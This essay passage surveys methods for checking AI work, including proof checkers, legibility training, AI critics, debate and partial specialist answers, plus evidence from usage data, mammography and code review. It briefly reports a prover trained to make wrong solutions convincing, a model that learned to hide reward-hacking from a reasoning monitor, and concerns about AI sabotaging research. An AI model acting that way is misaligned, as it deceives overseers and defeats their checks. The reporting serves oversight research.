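Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to check that the statement means what its author intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but are false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts these lines as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

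A slip that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone stating Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean accidentally restricted the exponent *n* to multiples of 4, the statement would be true and Fermat himself could have proved it. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader would think it covered the whole theorem.

Anthropic could rule this out for Fermat because Mathlib, a library of Lean code that human experts check, already contained the statement, and a program confirmed that the two matched. This is harder to rule out for the classification of simple groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents proved it. The proof is good evidence that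 no faulty definition left a group off the list, because the claim that the list is complete would then be false and Lean would not have accepted a proof of it. But the proof is not evidence against a definition that let in too many groups, since that would only make the claim easier to prove.

Even so, the proof checker leaves people far less to check. The definitions make up only about one line in 7,700, and their locations are known. A blind spot confined to those lines is much less worrying than errors that could be anywhere in 43 million lines, although reading the definitions properly takes someone who knows both Lean and group theory.

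People also have to notice what a proof leaves out. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code by Buzzard's count. In about 38 of those, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but anyone who assumed the Lean code proved the main theorem would have been wrong for about 13% of the 290 papers.

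Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers rewritten in Lean by AI, carries a notice that people still need to check that the formal statements match the originals. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

Most work outside mathematics has no agreed statement to start from. Keles observes that two people would be unlikely to write the same tests for the same system. A company could prove that its payroll software follows a specification and still pay people wrongly because nobody specified what happens when an employee changes jobs mid-month.

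### Proofs that nobody understands yet

Many mathematicians are unhappy with this arrangement even when the statement is right. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. Famous problems used to be good landmarks because nobody could solve them without new ideas, which others then spent years discussing and simplifying. The medallists fear that large numbers of results that are merely true or false will disrupt this process.

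Buzzard's reaction to the Fermat project gives the objection some support. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), calls his own belief in Lean-checked theorems basically an appeal to authority. He believes them, but doesn't think he knows them until he has studied the proofs.

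Human checking doesn't guarantee understanding either. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls going through a manuscript as a new graduate student until he felt he had checked every step, but he couldn't explain the intuition behind it when his adviser asked. He gave up on fully understanding several other famous results and trusted their authors. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before. The human proof of the classification was already too long for any one person to absorb.

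Nobody needs to understand a proof to catch a false step in it, but people do need understanding to write good definitions, notice that a statement isn't the one they meant and decide what to ask next. The medallists make the related point that years of training produced both answers and people able to formulate new questions. If AI supplies the answers directly, there may eventually be fewer people who can judge the 5,600 lines that matter. The loss of junior work in the economic model of Catalini and colleagues involves the same mechanism, which the declaration does not measure.

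### Training an AI to be easier to check

Where no proof checker exists, developers can try to make the AI's explanations easier to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They first showed that a model trained only to get right answers writes solutions that are harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging them.

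The remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier is trained on problems with known answers to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. In its "helpful" role, the prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The sneaky solutions expose the verifier's weaknesses, so the next verifier is less likely to accept wrong solutions, and the helpful prover has to write more clearly to get its correct ones accepted.

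People took no part in the training, but they became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training progressed. However, the prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained only to give correct answers.

Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how many errors get past the reviewer. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the complementing AI made 5 errors on 100 hard cases and the reviewer missed 2 of them. Suppose training for legibility doubled the errors to 10 but cut the share that the reviewer misses from 40% to 15%. Then 1.5 errors would get through instead of 2. If a later fault made the AI wrong on half of the hard cases, 7.5 errors would get through instead of 20. Overseers would have a much better chance of noticing when the more legible AI fails, even though it makes more mistakes.

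In the same experiment, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. The game therefore also trains a model to make wrong answers convincing, and clear writing helps an overseer only if the model is trying to be right. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model read another's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. When they also penalised the second model for reasoning that looked like cheating, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this kind of deception in the helpful prover by checking its answers against a key, which isn't available for the work that most needs oversight.

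A chess experiment shows that playing well with a weaker partner is a different skill from playing strong chess. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, paired strong engines with versions of Maia, an engine that imitates human players. In one game, chance decides before each turn which partner moves. In the other, one partner names the type of piece to move and the other chooses the move. Engines built to allow for the weaker partner did better in these games than a leading engine with the same kind of partner, although they were weaker at ordinary chess. A strong attack is of little use if the partner has to find the next move and can't. Both partners were programs, and the weaker one never had to find the stronger one's mistakes, so the result is evidence about cooperation more than about checking.

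### AI critics and debate

An AI can also help by pointing out flaws in another AI's work. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) argued that judging work is generally easier than producing it, and that a critic makes judging easier still. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but if a critic names the faulty line and an input that makes the program fail, a person can try that input.

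A good criticism gives the reader something small to check, unlike the arguments that Shi and colleagues showed people. *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the summarising task that Leike described. In that task, people found about 50% more flaws when they could read a model's criticisms.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained an AI critic to find errors in computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The critic was better than people at finding bugs, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

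Leike also proposed a way to measure such methods when nobody knows the right answers. Researchers take a real response from an AI and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They then show each person one version at random, with or without the help of a critic, and see whether the person finds the flaw. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they can check the person's answer. An audience member objected that a person or a critic might recognise signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to rule out. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than the ones an AI makes by itself. Still, the design is particularly well suited to AI that complements people, because researchers can place the flaws in the cases people find hard.

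In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, on the theory that each will expose the other's lies. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) with questions about stories the judges hadn't read. The debaters had the text, and a tool showed the judge which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without a debate or the story.

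That large gain may depend on the set-up, in which the judges could understand the story but lacked information that a genuine quotation can supply. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used weaker language models as judges and added tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judge had all the information but less ability. Judges still did better with debate than when they heard from a single AI that might be arguing for the wrong answer. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate had a clear benefit only when the judge couldn't see the text.

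Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) extended the question to much stronger AIs in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one, and measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A 400-point gap means the stronger player is expected to win about ten games in eleven. At that gap, they estimate that oversight would succeed 52% of the time in debate and 10% of the time in a game about finding hidden backdoors in code. The success rates fell further as the AI under oversight became stronger. The games are simplified, but the results suggest that a weaker overseer's success depends heavily on the task, and that debate is one of the more favourable ones.

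### Specialists who can only rule things out

Some questions are too broad for any single expert. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be quite sure it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2026) uses such partial answers to measure an AI's accuracy without anyone knowing the right answers.

In the simplest case, each question has *K* options and a specialist rules out one wrong option, with every wrong option equally likely to be the one. An AI that makes a mistake then has one chance in *K* − 1 of choosing the option that the specialist ruled out. So

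estimated accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × share of the AI's answers that specialists ruled out

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions with five options each, and specialists have ruled out 50 of its answers. Those 50 represent about 200 mistakes, so its accuracy is about 80%. Partial answers carry less information than full ones, so in this example an organisation would need nearly five times as many for an equally precise estimate. That can still be worthwhile if hardly anyone can give a full answer. The method can also combine a few full answers with many partial ones, and an AI system can use the partial answers to improve itself.

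This lets overseers notice a failure on cases they can't solve. In the example of 1,000 cases, the complementing AI's error rate on the 100 hard ones rose from 5% to 50%. If those cases had five options each, specialists would have ruled out about one of the AI's answers before the failure and 12 or 13 after it. They would know that something had changed, though not which of the remaining answers were wrong.

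The weak point is the assumption about which options specialists rule out. Suppose that on each hard question, one tempting wrong option accounts for all the AI's mistakes. If specialists rule out only the other wrong options, they will never rule out the AI's answer, and the AI's estimated accuracy will be 100% however often it is wrong. An organisation can reduce this risk by picking an option at random and sending it to a specialist in that option's field, but the specialist still has to recognise the tempting option as wrong.

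### Research with no quick test

Leike claimed that academic research, including alignment research, is also easier to judge than to produce. Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about whether AI could automate alignment research, agrees only in part. He separates empirical alignment research, which people can judge by running experiments, from conceptual alignment research, which they can judge mainly by thinking about it. For example, a claim that a new training method makes models lie less is empirical, since other researchers can repeat the training and count the lies. An argument that a far more capable AI would stay honest once nobody could stop it is conceptual, because the experiment that would settle it is too dangerous to run.

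Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking empirical work, because people have a good record of judging ordinary science. Such work is still harder to judge than a task where the only aim is a higher score. He considers human thought a comparatively weak test of conceptual work, and notes that researchers already disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

All the methods in this section need something that conceptual work lacks. A proof checker needs a precise statement, and finding one is much of the difficulty in a conceptual question. Legibility training needs problems with known answers. A critic can point to a supposed flaw in an argument, but people may disagree about whether it is a flaw, just as they disagreed about the argument. Specialists can rule out options only if someone has drawn up a list that includes the right one.

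Carlsmith points out that people can also judge work by the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory may still trust it because physics professors wrote it. There is usually good evidence that human researchers were trying to get things right, but such evidence is harder to get for an AI, especially one that might be sabotaging the research.

Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first. AIs could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight, such as when critics help and how to detect sabotage, and people could then use the methods that passed to judge conceptual work. This is a sensible order, and much of the evidence above comes from experiments of that type. But researchers can score an oversight method only on questions whose answers they know or can plant, and a method that works on those may not work on others. Determining whether it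 will is partly a conceptual problem, and people would have to judge the AI's answer to it without the method's help.

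## What systems in use show about where AI works and who checks it

Proof checkers, critics and partial answers from specialists help only if people use AI for work that these methods can check. Records of everyday AI use give some idea of whether people do.

### What people use AI for

The most detailed public records come from Anthropic, which matches samples of conversations with Claude to a US government list of work tasks. In a million conversations from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 tasks, but the ten most common made up 24% of the total. The most common task, correcting software errors, accounted for 6% of conversations and about 10% of the requests that businesses sent to Claude through their own programs. In a later report, Anthropic (2026) found that use was somewhat less concentrated by February 2026, but computing and mathematical tasks still accounted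 for 35% of conversations.

Users can check a corrected program fairly quickly by running it to see whether the error has gone. That fits Catalini and colleagues' view that AI spread first where checking was easy. Other popular uses fit it less well. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced, and the most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Someone who asks for an explanation often doesn't know the subject well enough to judge the answer, and checking a report may mean looking up every claim in it.

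Most people seem to use Claude to save time on work they could do themselves, as the economic models would predict. In the November data, Claude estimated that users could have completed 82% of a large group of software requests without it, and 96% of requests about everyday life. It also estimated that the software requests would take a professional 3.3 hours on average, compared with about 15 minutes for a user working with AI. The other 18% of software requests are more worrying for oversight, because someone who couldn't have written a program can still run it but probably won't notice a security hole in it.

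Claude made all these estimates by reading transcripts, and Anthropic tested only whether they were roughly right. Claude also judged whether its own work succeeded, and put the success rate for the software requests at 61%. An error it failed to notice would count as a success. Most importantly, a transcript usually ends before the user relies on the code or sends the report, so the data show what people ask for but very little about whether they check what they get.

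In *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025) had a language model rate tasks on 35 traits and compared the ratings with how often people used Claude for each task. Use was slightly higher for tasks that call for new ideas (a correlation of 0.17) and slightly lower for tasks with predictable results (−0.14). Both correlations are very weak, and predictability is a poor stand-in for checkability because some results, such as the solution to a new sudoku, are hard to predict but easy to check.

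Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, came closer to measuring checkability. They scored 17,951 tasks for how easily developers could train an AI on them by trial and error, with ease of checking as one of eight traits. They then compared the scores with an older measure of whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Across all occupations the two measures had a correlation of 0.91, largely because physical work scores low on both. Among digital tasks the correlation fell to 0.38, and to −0.10 when people instead of an AI had made the older ratings. Editors and physicists, for example, do a lot of work that a language model can speed up but that is hard to check. The scores describe what AI could do, and nobody has yet compared them with what people use it for.

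These findings suggest that AI use is concentrated in programming, some of which is quick to check. Outside programming, use does not seem to closely track how easy the work is to check or how weak people are at it. How people use AI is also changing, which affects checking. In the median chat that produced a blog post or article, the user and Claude went back and forth 13 times. In Claude Code, which lets the model work on its own for longer, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Each exchange in a chat gives the user a chance to notice a problem, whereas the Claude Code user may see only the finished article.

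### Breast screening with one radiologist instead of two

Medicine offers stronger evidence, because researchers can follow patients after the AI and the doctor have assessed them. In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

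The trial therefore combined routing with assistance, and no mammogram went to the AI alone. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI support had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers, without raising more false alarms.

Finding more cancers is encouraging, but the count leaves out any that both the AI and the radiologist missed. Some of the extra cancers may also have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

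Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. Typically, a woman notices a lump and further tests establish what it is. That diagnosis doesn't depend on what anyone saw in the original mammogram, so it can expose mistakes that the AI and the radiologist shared. Some interval cancers start growing only after the screening, so no reader could have found them. But women were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of such cancers.

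The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 women. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presents this as a reduction, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be chance. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) is more accurate, since "noninferior" means the new method was not worse by more than a margin the researchers had fixed in advance. The result is still impressive because the method removed nearly half of the reading.

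The evidence was firmer for an improvement in the share of all cancers that screening caught, which rose from 73.8% to about 80%. These figures imply that screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused trouble.

In a scheme like this, the single radiologist may read a mammogram less carefully when the AI has given it a low score. If that had happened often, the missed cancers should have shown up later as interval cancers, but there was no sign of an increase in these. MASAI is therefore good evidence that an AI can replace the second reader of most mammograms, but not evidence for removing the first reader.

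### Whether doctors lose skill

MASAI followed patients, not radiologists, so it can't show whether years of working with AI would make radiologists worse at reading mammograms without it. Economists' models predict that people lose skill when they stop practising, but there is little direct evidence of this among people who use AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews the best-known evidence, a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI can mark possible ones on the screen. The study compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI in the periods before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or by about a fifth.

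If the doctors really had become worse at searching, they would also be worse at overseeing the AI, because only they can find an adenoma that the AI fails to mark.

The fall may not reflect lost skill. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find. The study covered only 19 doctors and didn't report how long they spent on the inspection. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, which Margondai and colleagues find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection seems weaker than the others, since a small study can easily miss a real decline in a rarer outcome. An earlier randomised trial found that this type of AI didn't improve detection, and doctors who gain little from a tool have less reason to depend on it.

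Even a real fall in detection could have a cause other than lost skill. Doctors used to the AI might search less carefully without it, even though they could still search as well as before if they tried. That would be easier to fix than lost skill, but patients would be no better off in the meantime. The measure also depends on the doctor being studied, because adenomas that nobody finds go unrecorded. A second examination of the same patients would show how many the doctors missed. For now, the Polish result is mainly a reason to run a better study.

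Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether relying on automation weakens people's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite research showing that pilots' manual flying skills survive automation fairly well, but their awareness of the situation and ability to diagnose failures, the skills an overseer needs most, decline. Two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But calculators rarely make errors, so the students had little need to catch them.

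Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users of Claude, and 68% said they learned more with AI. People who handed over whole tasks were about as likely to say so as everyone else. But the respondents had chosen to keep using Claude and to answer the survey, and Anthropic cautions that people can lose skills while reporting that they learn more.

### Twice as much code and less human review

Software companies record every code change and every review, so they can see what happens to checking when output grows quickly. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

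The average active developer made 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer began using AI, allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and found a gain of about 50%. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so this estimate is less reliable than one from a randomised trial.

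The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes. Combining the company's review rates with the growth in total volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 changes it used to handle:

| What human reviewers did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review the change | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

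People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold. To compensate, the company used AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. An AI now often checked code that another AI had written, and the two may well make the same mistakes.

He and colleagues looked for damage by counting reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change. Reverts did not rise as a share of all changes. This is somewhat reassuring, because a sudden increase in broken code would almost certainly have forced developers to undo more of it. Some faults are noticed without a reviewer, for instance when a page stops loading and customers complain.

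Developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is the best remedy. If 4% of changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of those, the revert rate is 2%. If 8% are faulty but developers revert only a quarter, the rate is still 2%. A company that reviews less could therefore see a steady revert rate while its code gets worse. The revert rate also doesn't reflect security holes that nobody has exploited yet, or code that works now but will be hard to modify later.

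Developers can also repair a fault by adding new code, which doesn't count as a revert. He and colleagues estimate that, at the company's April 2026 level of AI use, adopting AI multiplied each developer's bug fixes by 2.6 and total changes by 1.8. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code. They found that after making an AI-written change, a developer was no more likely to fix a bug in that part of the code than to add a feature. This is a crude test, and they conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

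A company that keeps human checks may gain less from AI. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools saved up to 180% more batches of code (commits), but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people install.

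Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the difference to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and launching apps. This is plausible, and their estimates suggest that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at those stages. On these averages, a release now contains more than twice as many commits as before. If a team still spends the same time checking each release, it spends less than half as long on each commit.

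The number of releases doesn't measure how good they are. Across four large app marketplaces, new apps generally became more common, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Popularity is also a poor test of whether software works correctly, because plenty of people use a faulty app if they don't notice its faults.

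The decline in human review goes beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations with AI-related projects. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Reviewers seem to be giving each line less attention in general, although some of the "other" changes probably contained AI code that left no trace.

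*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that about two thirds of the open-source changes people made with AI came from contributors who didn't own the part of the code they were changing. Among these changes made with AI, reviewers approved those by contributors with little ownership faster, and with less scrutiny, than those by core members. The reverse was true of changes people made without AI. If ownership is a fair guide to how well someone knows the code, AI is helping people work where they know least, and others are checking that work less, which is close to the worry about AI that complements people. The study doesn't establish that the code was worse, and these may have been small, simple changes that needed little review.

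### How soon errors come to light

These fields differ in how quickly they learn about errors and in whether the evidence depends on the people or AI under study:

| Evidence | When it arrives | Who or what finds the error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's rating of its own success | At once | The AI that did the work |
| Adenomas found in colonoscopies | During the procedure | The doctor whose skill is in question |
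| Reverted code | When somebody notices a fault | Developers, sometimes after a crash or complaint |
| Interval cancers | Up to two years later, or more | Symptoms and later medical tests |

The most independent evidence takes the longest to arrive. Software companies could collect better evidence about missed errors, because tests can run within seconds and a company could pick a few accepted changes at random for a thorough human review. None of the software studies includes such a review, so although software has the quickest tests, its evidence about missed errors is weaker than that from breast screening.

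MASAI is also the only one of these studies that randomly assigned who got AI. In the others, people chose to use it, or a clinic or company introduced it while other things were changing. As far as the studies describe them, the systems weren't trained around their users' weaknesses. The AI in the Swedish trial was a commercial product that scored cancer risk, and it complemented radiologists because of how the trial divided the reading. We can therefore learn more from these results about how to divide work than about how to train an AI.

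Independent evidence can still come too late or be too sparse to be useful. At the rate in MASAI's AI group, a clinic that screened 5,000 women would expect about eight interval cancers. If a faulty software update doubled the rate, the clinic would see about 16, but chance alone might occasionally produce 12 or 13. The clinic could take two years to collect even this uncertain evidence, and would keep screening women with the faulty system in the meantime. The wait would be hardest to avoid with an AI trained to find the cancers that radiologists miss.
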